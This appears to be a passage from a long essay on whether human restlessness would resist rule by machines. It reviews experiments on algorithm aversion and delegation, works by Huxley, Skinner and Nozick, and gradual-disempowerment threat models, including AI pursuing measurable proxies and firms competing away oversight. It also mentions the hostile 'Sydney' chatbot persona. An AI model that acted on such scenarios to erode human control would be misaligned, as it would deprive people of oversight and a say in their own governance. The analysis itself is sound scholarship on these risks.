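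Before chatbots, most research on people's trust in machines used simple statistical models. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, gave the field one of its best-known terms. Across five studies, participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. They could then tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Participants who had first seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though its mistakes were smaller than the humans'.

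The same three researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' scores on a standardized test, and chose between using only their own forecasts and a model's. In one experiment, just under half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about 70% when they could adjust each forecast a little.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate, and could then revise their guess. The second estimate was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm,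 and 30% when they thought it came from people. They also found that this preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because Logg's participants received advice and kept the final say, while Dietvorst's were deciding whether to give up the final say. The kind of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that, according to MIT Sloan, covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants. It found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not have to be tailored to an individual, as in predicting a product's sales.

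A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person rated a human's service and another rated an AI's, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues think the resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. A dislike that small would not stop many people from using a clearly better machine.

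### Handing over to AI agents

More recent experiments suggest that some of what looked like distrust of machines is reluctance to let anyone else decide. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one about hiring and one about forecasting, in which the same participants could delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

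In these experiments, people were more willing to give up a decision to a machine than to another person. This is some evidence against the idea that human pride would make people especially unwilling to obey machines. People may have preferred the machine because handing a decision to a program doesn't mean accepting another person as a superior.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people use a language model when they can ignore it. The 243 participants, in groups of three, traded coloured chips worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. An "advisor" suggested a move, which the player could change. A "coach" commented on a move the player had drafted. A "delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

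When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. One participant liked the advisor because "I still have full control." Another who chose the delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

Players often altered or ignored the advisor's suggestions in favour of more cautious, even-looking swaps. In games with the advisor, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created about 20% more value than those that people proposed unaided. Zhu and colleagues argue that people got worse results by keeping control, because only the groups with access to the delegate clearly did better than groups without AI. But even that gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

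The preference for the advisor doesn't reliably show how much people would give up to keep control, either. In simulations, all-AI groups captured about 11% more of the available value than human groups had, but the researchers deliberately did not tell participants this, so they couldn't knowingly give up that value to keep control. Players also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and waiting for the AI took more than ten of them, which made the advisor harder to use well.

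How much people know about a machine's accuracy also affects how soon they delegate to it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested people on grammar, travel and questions about images. The more accurate they believed the AI to be, the more they delegated to it. As they watched it perform, they revised those beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If a run of good answers should have raised someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 60% to 80%, it would typically have risen to about 70%. Slow updating delays delegation while machines are improving, and an observer could easily mistake that delay for a love of independence. It could also keep people relying on a machine that had become worse.

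TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarizes experiments on lottery choices in which most participants were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that simply picked the option with the highest expected value. Noticeably fewer would delegate to one that studied their earlier choices and tried to choose as they would have. Dostoevsky's underground man would have understood their reluctance, since he was most insulted by the thought of a table that predicted his own desires. The summary does not show that the participants shared his reason, and they may just have trusted the simpler rule more.

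The best recent evidence about everyday life is *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional work or matters of physical and mental health. Those who worried that automating a task would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it automated. That worry resembles the wish for challenge in the restlessness argument.

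Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while people stay involved or keep the final say. Their results suggest that people care more about being involved than about having the final say. They asked everyone who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. In about 66% of the usable answers, people wanted it to help or work alongside them, and in 48% they wanted it to carry out the task itself. In only 8.8% did they explicitly keep a right to review, approve or override what it did. Some people may have taken that right for granted, and many may not have thought about it.

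### From a $20 bet to a lifetime

All of these studies involve small stakes and short periods, and many of the participants were students. It's hard to know whether this makes the wish for control look stronger or weaker than it is. A person might give up $2 for the fun of relying on herself but refuse to give up a tenth of her salary for it. She might also readily delegate a quiz question but fight to keep control over her children's schooling.

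The participants also come mostly from North America and Europe, where many people grow up with the idea that choosing for oneself is a mark of adulthood. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper tested how far the effect of choosing varies with culture. They gave children in San Francisco word puzzles that the children had chosen, that an experimenter had chosen, or that the children believed their mothers had chosen. Anglo-American children did best when they had chosen for themselves, whereas Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen. The Asian American children still cared who made the decision, but they were happy for it to be someone they trusted and felt close to. People might one day place some of that trust in a machine they had grown up with.

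A more basic limitation of these experiments is that people could usually take back control in the next round and could always go home afterwards. The restlessness argument is about subordination that people could not leave. Someone who lets an AI agent make ten trades has not agreed to let it make every trade for ever, so willingness to delegate in an experiment is weak evidence that people would accept permanent rule.

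The experiments also measure the value of control one decision at a time. A person with a 10% control premium would hand over her savings when the program became good enough, then her tax return, and later her choice of doctor. Each time, she would weigh the machine's advantage against the value of controlling that one decision. She might value control over her life as a whole much more, but she would never have been asked about it.

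### How little control is enough?

Experiments have found a wish for control, at least in the populations tested. In the quiz and the project experiment, people would pay on average between 8% and 17% of what was at stake to have control, though many in the quiz would pay nothing. A preference this weak would be more likely to delay the spread of better machines than to prevent it. Even the delay might be short if people will accept a little control instead of full control.

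Work on adjustable forecasts suggests that many people will accept a machine's predictions if they have some influence over them, and that they hardly mind how much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants adjust a model's predictions, which ranged from the 1st to the 100th percentile, by up to ten, five or two points. About 70% chose to use the model, whichever limit they were given.

People can also give up more privacy when they feel in control. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a large field study in which a company's customers received consent forms that met European privacy law and gave them more information and control over their data. The customers allowed more use of their data. They may have understood the consequences better, or, as Irlenbusch cautions, the appearance of control may merely have reassured them.

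People had real control in both studies. The forecasters could move the prediction by up to two points and knew that this was the limit, and the customers could refuse. People who discovered that their controls were connected to nothing might be angrier than if they had never had any, much as the students who had been promised a free choice of records came to like the missing one more. A system could avoid this without deceiving anyone by giving people real but small control over every decision, like the forecasters' two points.

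## Could machines satisfy restlessness instead of provoking it?

If many people will settle for a small share of control, a machine-run society might give them that share and keep them busy with other things. Restless people would pose little danger if entertainment used up their energy, if their taste for new things made them better customers, or if they had never known any other kind of society. The society's designers might even learn to change what people want. Writers described all these possibilities long before any machine could run a society.

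### Keeping people amused

*Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which the French law student Étienne de La Boétie wrote in about 1548, retells an ancient story about King Cyrus of Persia. The people of Sardis, the capital of Lydia, had rebelled against Cyrus. He did not want to sack so fine a city or pay for an army to police it, so he opened brothels, taverns and public games there, and never had to use force against the Lydians again. La Boétie thought most tyrants followed the same policy without announcing it. He was repeating a legend to make a moral point, so the story is better evidence that the idea of pacifying people with pleasure is old than that it works.

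*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) imagines a society built on satisfying restlessness. Its World State grows babies in bottles, trains each caste to love its work, and hands out soma, a drug that brings instant bliss with no side effects. To satisfy the taste for danger, it also requires everyone to have a monthly treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenaline so that people feel the physical effects of fear and rage in safety.

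Some people in the novel remain dissatisfied, and the World State sends them to islands. Mustapha Mond, one of its ten Controllers, tells the would-be poet Helmholtz Watson that this is a reward, because he will meet the most interesting men and women in the world there. Watson asks for an island with a bad climate, which he thinks will help him write. Exile removes the people most likely to lead a revolt and gives them good company, but they need Mond's permission to go. When John, an outsider who has claimed the right to be unhappy, asks to join them, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment of keeping him in civilisation.

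A generation later, Huxley (1958) argued in *Brave New World Revisited* that governments control people better with rewards than with punishments, which stop an act for a while but leave the wish to do it. His real-world example was the Soviet Union, which paid its engineers and scientists well and let them think more or less as they liked within their own fields, but punished them if they strayed into ideology or politics. These people had challenging work and recognition for it, but no say in who governed them.

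Alexis de Tocqueville, a French political writer, had imagined a milder despotism in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). It would provide for people's needs and pleasures and manage their main affairs, like a father who wanted his children never to grow up. Tocqueville thought its web of small, detailed rules, which even energetic people could not get through, would soften and bend people's wills without breaking them. Citizens would still vote, but they would leave their dependence only long enough to choose a master, and would console themselves that they had picked their own guardian. Such a government would not need soma or a secret plan, and software could apply its rules more cheaply than clerks.

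However, someone has to keep providing this comfort. Huxley compares contented subjects to dodos, which gave up flying because they could feed themselves on the ground. He expected people to demand their freedom back whenever rations fell, then give it up again when times improved. He thought older dictators fell partly because they could never supply enough bread and circuses. Highly productive machines might remove that limit.

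### The appetite for new things

A restless person may just want the next thing rather than to be soothed. In *The Machine Age*, the British economic historian Skidelsky (2023) argues that insatiable wants, some natural and some deliberately created, sustain demand for machines. He starts with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren would need to work only three hours a day. Since then, Skidelsky writes, average real income per head in rich countries has risen about fivefold, but full-time hours have fallen only from about 50 a week to 40.

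If the share of people in work stayed about the same, an hour's work now earns roughly six times as much (5 × 50/40 = 6.25). People could have kept the living standards of 1930 by working about eight hours a week, but they mostly took more goods instead. Appetite explains only part of this. Skidelsky also says that work gives people meaning, and that many have to work longer than they would like because the gains have not gone to everyone.

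The desire for novelty can make people more dependent on machines, which is a difficulty for the restlessness argument because it treats that desire as a threat to machine rule. A man who quickly tires of every song he hears could learn the guitar, but it is easier to ask a program for another song. Each request gives the program's owner more information about what the man will want next. The more easily he gets bored, the more he uses the program. People who seek company from chatbots may come to rely on them in a similar way.

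George Orwell described a related cycle in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937). He argued that machines spoil people's taste, and that people then demand more machine-made goods, which require more machines. He compared the machine to a drug that is useful, dangerous and habit-forming.

The man with the endless songs is dependent but not yet subordinate, since he can still vote to break up the company that supplies them. His appetite only gives him more to lose by voting that way.

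### Custom and shrinking desires

La Boétie asked why millions obey one man whose only power is what they give him. His first answer was custom. People submit at first because they are forced to, but their children obey without regret, because nobody misses what he has never known. He tells of Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta, who raised two dogs from one litter, one in the kitchen and the other in the hunting field. When he put a bowl of soup and a hare in front of them, the kitchen dog ran to the soup and the hunting dog ran to the hare.

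In the same essay, La Boétie argues that there are always a few people who never become tame, and who would invent liberty if it had vanished from the earth. He thought they were ineffective under a tyrant, however many there were, because they could not speak freely and did not know one another. Modern communications would make it easier for such people to meet, but also for whoever ran the network to notice them.

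Some experimental evidence supports the power of custom. People rated an unfamiliar technology more favourably when Smiley and Fisher (2022) told them it dated from before their birth rather than after it. Butler's treatise on machines similarly relied on people growing used to gradual change. Liking an older technology is very different from accepting rule by machines, but the finding suggests that each generation may take for granted machines that its parents argued about.

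Custom can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which are desires that have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can have. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, people do not notice the shift, whereas a monk might deliberately decide to want less.

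A woman who would have enjoyed sitting on her town council may come to find local politics dull if a program sets the town's budget. She could then truthfully tell a pollster that she doesn't want a say in it. Something like this may have happened on a small scale when people became more favourable to lower speed limits after learning that the limits were certain to take effect. Elster doubted that such resignation proves a plot by rulers, since people can become resigned on their own even if rulers benefit.

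### Control that nobody feels

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought a community could deliberately shape its members' desires, and that this would be good. In his novel *Walden Two* (1948), a planner named Frazier says the members follow a stricter code than people did under the old system, yet feel free because they are doing what they want. The planners use rewards to control what members want to do, and Frazier says the result is "no restraint and no revolt". Huxley described Walden Two as a place where everyone behaves as they ought to, without coercion, and is happy and creative.

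Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) argues that people have learned to resist control that hurts, such as threats and beatings, but have few defences against control through rewards because it gives them no reason to escape. This fits the research on reactance, since people who feel no threat to their freedom have nothing to react against. Skinner's laboratory work also suggests how a system might satisfy the taste for risk. Pigeons peck a key very persistently when food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks, and Skinner compared this to gambling. A system that offered small, uncertain prizes might keep Pascal's gambler, who would be bored if he played for nothing, playing all his life.

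Running a human community this way has proved harder. Readers of *Walden Two* founded a commune called Twin Oaks in Virginia in 1967. It has lasted, but its members soon gave up most of the behavioural engineering.

Drugs, genes and persuasion are more direct ways to alter desires. Huxley thought a dictator would not need to force tranquillizers on anyone, because American doctors were already writing 48 million prescriptions for them a year. He expected genetic standardization to remain impractical for a long time. He also discussed a cinema experiment in which hidden messages had supposedly raised popcorn sales by 50%, but noted that it had no controls. James Vicary, the marketer behind it, later admitted that he had too little data for a meaningful result.

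In 1958 Huxley also cited polls in which most American teenagers had no faith in democratic institutions and would happily let experts rule them if they could keep their standard of living. Ten years later, many of that generation were marching against segregation and the Vietnam War, although they still had plenty of television and tranquillizers. Huxley had allowed for this, writing that under altered circumstances they might grow up to fight for freedom. The tools that worried him were evidently too crude to keep that generation quiet, though better ones might work.

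One old restraint on using such tools is that governments need alert workers and soldiers. Huxley recalls a biochemist's joke that the United States should give the Soviet people fifty billion doses of a tranquillizer, since a drowsy population would lose any contest with an alert one. That restraint would weaken if machines could run a government's factories and armies without people.

### The experience machine

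The best-known test of whether pleasant experiences are enough is *The Experience Machine*, by the American philosopher Nozick (1974). He imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They choose the next two years of experiences from a large library, and once inside they believe it is really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse. He argued that they want to do things as well as feel as if they had done them, and that they want to be a certain kind of person, which he thought was impossible for someone floating in a tank.

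He then imagined further machines to make up for what the first one lacked. One would turn people into whoever they wished to be, and another would produce in the world whatever results they would have produced themselves. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about these machines. In a 1989 version, he added that someone on the machine would apparently make no choices, and that people want to actually choose, not just appear to.

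Most people refuse the original offer. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), about 84% of 79 students preferred reality. Leaving such a machine is a different choice, which Felipe De Brigard tested in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told American undergraduates to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation, that someone had plugged them in by mistake, and that they could now stay or go back to their real lives. According to the wording reproduced in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), anyone who stayed would lose all memory of the offer.

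De Brigard varied what awaited people outside the machine, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results of three versions. The philosopher Basil Smith later tried a similar scenario on a broader sample from two countries, and emphasized that people who left would have to start their lives over. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American adults recruited online whether they would enter the machine, rather than leave it. The table lists the share who chose the machine in each case.

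| What participants imagined | Survey | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, with Nozick's original offer | Weijers | 16% |
| Outside, with an updated offer | Weijers | 42% |
| Outside, with family and friends already in machines of their own | Weijers | 68% |
| Inside, with no details of real life | De Brigard | 46% |
| Inside, with a real life quite unlike the present one | De Brigard | 59% |
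| Inside, with a real life as a rich artist in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Inside, with a real life in a maximum-security prison | De Brigard | 87% |
| Inside, with a new life to start from scratch | Smith | 71% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions only that 13% of De Brigard's participants chose reality, which makes the effect look overwhelming. That figure comes from the prison version, in which people may have stayed just to avoid prison. Each of these versions had about 24 participants, so the figures are imprecise. In the version that gave no details of real life, 13 people wanted to leave and 11 to stay, which is compatible with anything from about a third to nearly three-quarters of similar students wanting to leave.

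De Brigard attributes the result to people's attachment to the life they have, whether or not it is real. He still holds this view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he points to people who find meaning in Second Life, an online virtual world. Smith thought relationships explained much of the result, since leaving the machine meant losing everyone the participants knew. Weijers's later survey gives this some support. When family and friends had all gone into machines, the share choosing to enter rose by 26 percentage points, although participants would never meet the real people again in either case.

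Other changes to the story also shift the answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share willing to accept rose from 29% to 53% when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. But the pill changes only how people feel and leaves them in the real world. Some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, 55% favoured the machine. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found that trained philosophers judged only slightly more consistently than lay people.

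### Would people leave a comfortable subordination?

Together, the surveys suggest that people would object more to entering a comfortable captivity than to remaining in one. If so, their resistance would depend largely on how the captivity came about. Many people would refuse if a government offered everyone a place in the tank. But if they drifted into a similar condition over forty years, leaving would mean giving up their home, job and friends for something unknown.

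The prison version may be the most relevant to a society that depends on machines, because life outside would probably be hard. Someone who left might lose her doctor and food supply as well as her amusements. People might also never learn that they could leave, since in real life nobody is obliged to tell them.

About half of De Brigard's participants wanted to return to their real lives even when they were told nothing about them, which is still some encouragement for a defender of restlessness. But people can leave their own machines without allies and without overthrowing anyone. A ruler could let them go, as Mond does with Watson, and keep everyone else. The surveys also measured attitudes to illusion rather than obedience, so people might insist on living in the real world and not much mind who governed it.

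### Achievement, adaptation and danger

A critic of the experience machine can reply that simulated novelty would never satisfy the wish for real achievement. Nozick describes a man who wants real accomplishment and takes pride in his art, while his critics and friends only pretend to admire it and snicker behind his back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study by Richard Rowland in which more than 90% of participants thought a stranger should choose a life in touch with reality over an equally pleasant one on a machine. However, the study didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good.

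The deceived artist has an unfulfilled wish but feels no discontent, and he will rebel only if somebody tells him the truth. A machine-run society would not have to deceive people, because it could leave them real challenges. But it could not satisfy people who see achievement as governing or changing how others live, because that would mean giving them power.

Another reply is that people do not adapt to everything. Richard Lucas and colleagues, in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with life and on average recovered only partly, even after finding work again. If machines took most people's jobs, some unhappiness might therefore persist however well the machines provided for them.

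Lasting unhappiness need not lead to revolt, though. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. After the closure, the villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. Most were resigned rather than rebellious. They were also poor, so a well-fed population might react differently.

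Orwell objected in *The Road to Wigan Pier* that many of the qualities people admire, such as courage and strength, come into play only against danger, pain or difficulty, which mechanical progress tends to remove. He did not think hobbies would fill the gap, because it feels silly to do by hand what a machine next to you can do better. Apart from whether such a safe life would be good, his argument suggests that revolt against the machines would be less likely, since people who never needed courage may have little of it when they want to rebel.

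Orwell raised a different difficulty in a 1940 review. He thought a society like that of *Brave New World* would last only a couple of generations, because rulers who cared mainly for a good time would soon lose their vitality. This is a problem for people who rule through machines and share in the comforts, but it would not apply to an automated system with no desire for comfort.

### Telling satisfied desire from suppressed desire

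If a pollster asks people whether they are content with their government, a "yes" may come from someone who has all the control she wants, someone who has stopped wanting control, or someone who is afraid to complain. Identifying each would require different evidence.

Pollsters can partly get around people's fear of answering honestly by using a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "People should be able to overrule the system." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people probably agree with the fifth, although no individual has admitted it.

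This method would not detect an adaptive preference, because the woman who has come to find politics dull is not concealing an interest in it. A better test is to restore the missing option and see whether the desire returns. Her town could return the budget to the council, guarantee that the change would last, and train anyone who wanted to stand for election. If she then ran for a seat and enjoyed it, her indifference had probably been an adaptation to having no choice. If she served for a year and gladly returned to her garden, it was more likely a settled taste.

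Attachment to the familiar could still distort the answer, as it may have done in De Brigard's survey. To allow for this, researchers could randomly assign towns either to govern themselves or to let a program govern them, then let every town switch after ten years. If 80% of people in both groups voted to keep the system they had, habit would be the likely reason. If 80% in both groups voted for the program, they would seem to prefer it.

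Interrupting the supply of entertainment or drugs would also be informative. People might ask only for it to resume, or they might also ask who had been in charge of it. Huxley expected his grounded dodos to want their wings back at such moments, which would mean that comfort had only suppressed their desire for freedom.

None of these tests would work on people if drugs, genetic changes or upbringing had removed their desire for self-direction, because the desire would not return when they had the chance to govern themselves. Researchers would have to compare them with people who had grown up elsewhere, as Lycurgus compared two dogs raised differently. That comparison would be impossible if the same system had raised everyone.

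## How could people lose control when nobody chooses to?

The experience machine surveys suggest that people object most to captivity when someone offers it to them, but if the dependence argument is right, they could lose control without receiving such an offer.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought an early version of this argument to a wide audience in 2000 with his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The essay quotes a long passage about a society that lets machines make more and more of its decisions because the machines get better results. In that society, power shifts to the machines without anyone deliberately handing it over or any machine seizing it. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.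 He learned only afterwards that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning.

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline, which he called a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in *What Failure Looks Like*. He argued that machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, which is often a poor substitute for what they want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes and succeed partly by discouraging people from reporting them. As these systems spread, people would find it harder to notice the difference or do anything about it.

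### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed these worries into a fuller argument about the economy, culture and the state. They first ask why large institutions serve people's interests as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or shopping elsewhere. Another is that institutions can't run without people. A government that lets its workers starve loses tax revenue and soldiers, however little its leaders care about the workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

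By their figures, about 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. The two percentages overlap because one describes who earns the money and the other who spends it. A barista's wages count towards the 60%, and what she spends on rent and shoes counts towards the 70%. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying.

Suppose AI systems took over the barista's job and nearly everyone else's. By default, the money would go to whoever owned the systems. She could no longer go on strike, and because she would have less to spend, firms would have less reason to care what she liked. She could still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that her vote would protect her less once the government didn't need her work or her taxes. They expect institutions to drift away from what people want, and to drift faster where they already profit from doing harm, because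 AI would help them do it more efficiently. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did roughly what its owner asked.

### Ten firms and a penalty

Kulveit and colleagues think competition would drive much of the change, because firms that kept close human oversight would fall behind, as they do in the scenario from *Superintelligence Strategy*. A firm can also copy a program as often as its computers allow, while training another human expert takes years. And governments tax and regulate employing people much more heavily than using AI.

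Competition can push firms into giving up control even when all of them would be better off keeping it. Imagine ten firms in one market. Each can gain $3 million a year by handing its decisions to AI. But every handover makes the market harder for people to understand and correct, which costs each of the ten firms $0.5 million a year.

A firm that delegates gains 3 units and bears 0.5 of the 5 units of harm it causes, so it ends up 2.5 better off than if it hadn't delegated, whatever the other nine firms do. Its rivals bear the remaining 4.5.

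| Firms that delegate | Result for each firm that delegates | Result for each firm that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | −2 | – |

Once six firms have delegated, no firm is better off than when all ten kept control. The others still delegate, because even the last one can improve its result from −4.5 to −2 by doing so. All ten end at −2, although they could have stayed at 0.

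The ten managers might foresee this and promise one another to hold back, but each would still gain 2.5 by breaking the promise. A penalty that nobody can escape can remove this incentive. If a regulator charges 3 for every handover, a firm that delegates gains 3, loses 0.5 and pays 3, which leaves it 0.5 worse off than if it had held back. Any penalty above 2.5 makes delegating a loss for these firms. If some firms had more to gain than others, a penalty of 4.5, equal to the harm done to rivals, would work better. A firm would then delegate only if it gained more than 5, the total loss its handover causes across all ten firms.

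The penalty has to apply to every firm. If three of the firms are in a country that refuses to impose it, those three will delegate and make 1.5 each, while the seven that hold back will lose 1.5 each. Kulveit and colleagues fear that something similar could happen among states, and that the countries with the strongest economies would be those whose people have lost the most influence.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) proved a result with the same structure in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, the workers firms replace are also customers. A firm keeps all the savings from its layoffs but bears only a fraction of the lost spending, because its former workers also bought from its rivals. Each firm therefore automates too much, even if it foresees the result perfectly, and both workers and owners end up poorer. With one illustrative set of numbers, firms in a highly competitive market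 automate at twice the rate that would be best for them jointly. A monopolist would avoid this mistake because it would bear the whole loss.

Of the remedies tested in the model, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. A tax on profits does not help, because it takes the same proportion from firms that automate and firms that hold back. A universal basic income supports people but does not change firms' decisions about automation. The harm in this model is lost sales rather than lost control, and the basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the firms' products. The model is therefore better evidence of how the trap works than for any forecast.

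The ten-firm example is also optimistic because the firms themselves suffer from the loss of control, so they would welcome a penalty that bound them all. In reality, the harm might fall mainly on the public, and the firms would then lobby against the penalty.

### Fewer reasons to train people

People may stop learning a skill before any machine takes it over. Suppose a student is considering eight years of training in radiology, and a hospital is deciding whether to pay for it. If both expect AI to be reading the scans by the time she qualifies, she will choose another career and the hospital will buy software. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The expectation can help to fulfil itself, because a hospital short of radiologists has to rely on the software even if the software is worse than expected. The hospital will also have fewer people who can tell when the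 software is wrong.

### What oil states suggest

A government funded by its people's taxes has a financial reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need has helped make states more responsive to their citizens. If AI produced most of the wealth, the state would depend on AI companies for revenue instead. It would need people even less if machines also did the work of police and soldiers.

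Rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their people's work, are a partial precedent. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that labour-replacing AI would give governments and companies the incentives of such states. Public spending on schools and roads pays for itself when it raises what people earn and pay in tax. If tax revenue came from data centres instead, governments may see little return on schools. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and needs workers to extract it.

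The record of oil states is mixed. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had a single autocratic ruler. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with Oman's record. The paper gives sounder advice when it recommends that governments pass such a tax early, while they still depend on their citizens and have a reason to look after them.

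Eibl and Hertog think autocrats in oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt. This gives the restlessness argument some support, since rulers who didn't need their people's taxes still spent money to keep them quiet. But Omanis who got clinics and schools still had no power to remove their sultan. Similarly, restless people might win a generous income from a government that ran on AI without regaining any say over that government.

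Norway shows that a country can have both oil and democracy. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its voters can still remove the government. Drago and Laine point out that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and they doubt that many countries could copy it. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy, so a change in revenue sources would be a warning sign rather than proof that citizens had lost control.

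### When machines make the culture

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as a collection of beliefs, customs and stories that compete to spread. So far, all of them have needed human hosts, which has limited how harmful they can be. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. If programs could write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

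An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. People did much to spread the character, but it also survived because it was easy for models to reproduce.

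Culture is harder to protect than income because it influences what people want to protect. A woman who loses her job knows she has lost it, but if the songs, news and advice she grew up with all presented human government as quaint and unimportant, she might never want a say in it. Her indifference would be an adaptive preference like those Elster describes, and competition for her attention would have produced it without anyone planning it.

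Human culture could survive even if people lost control. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work and reach wide audiences, but their peoples have relatively little influence within the states they live in.

### How one loss feeds another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check, because correcting a problem in one can shift it to another. If automation cost people their wages, for instance, voters could have the government tax AI companies and share out the money. People who used to pay taxes would then live on government payments, so the government would have financial power over them, when they had once had some over it. If it later became corrupt or indifferent, they would have little to bargain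 with.

Companies could also turn economic power into political and cultural power, as tobacco companies did for decades through lobbying and advertising. An AI company might use its profits to campaign for looser rules and to make human oversight seem old-fashioned. Looser rules would bring in more profit, which could pay for more campaigning. People's private habits could also contribute. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, suggests that people who rely heavily on AI at work may outcompete those who don't, even if the results no longer reflect what people value.

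### Rich people with little influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their influence over the economy. Suppose 90% of an economy serves human wishes, and the economy then grows a hundredfold while that share falls to 5%. People would have more than five times as many resources as before (5 against 0.9), so few would feel poor, but 95% of economic activity would serve other ends.

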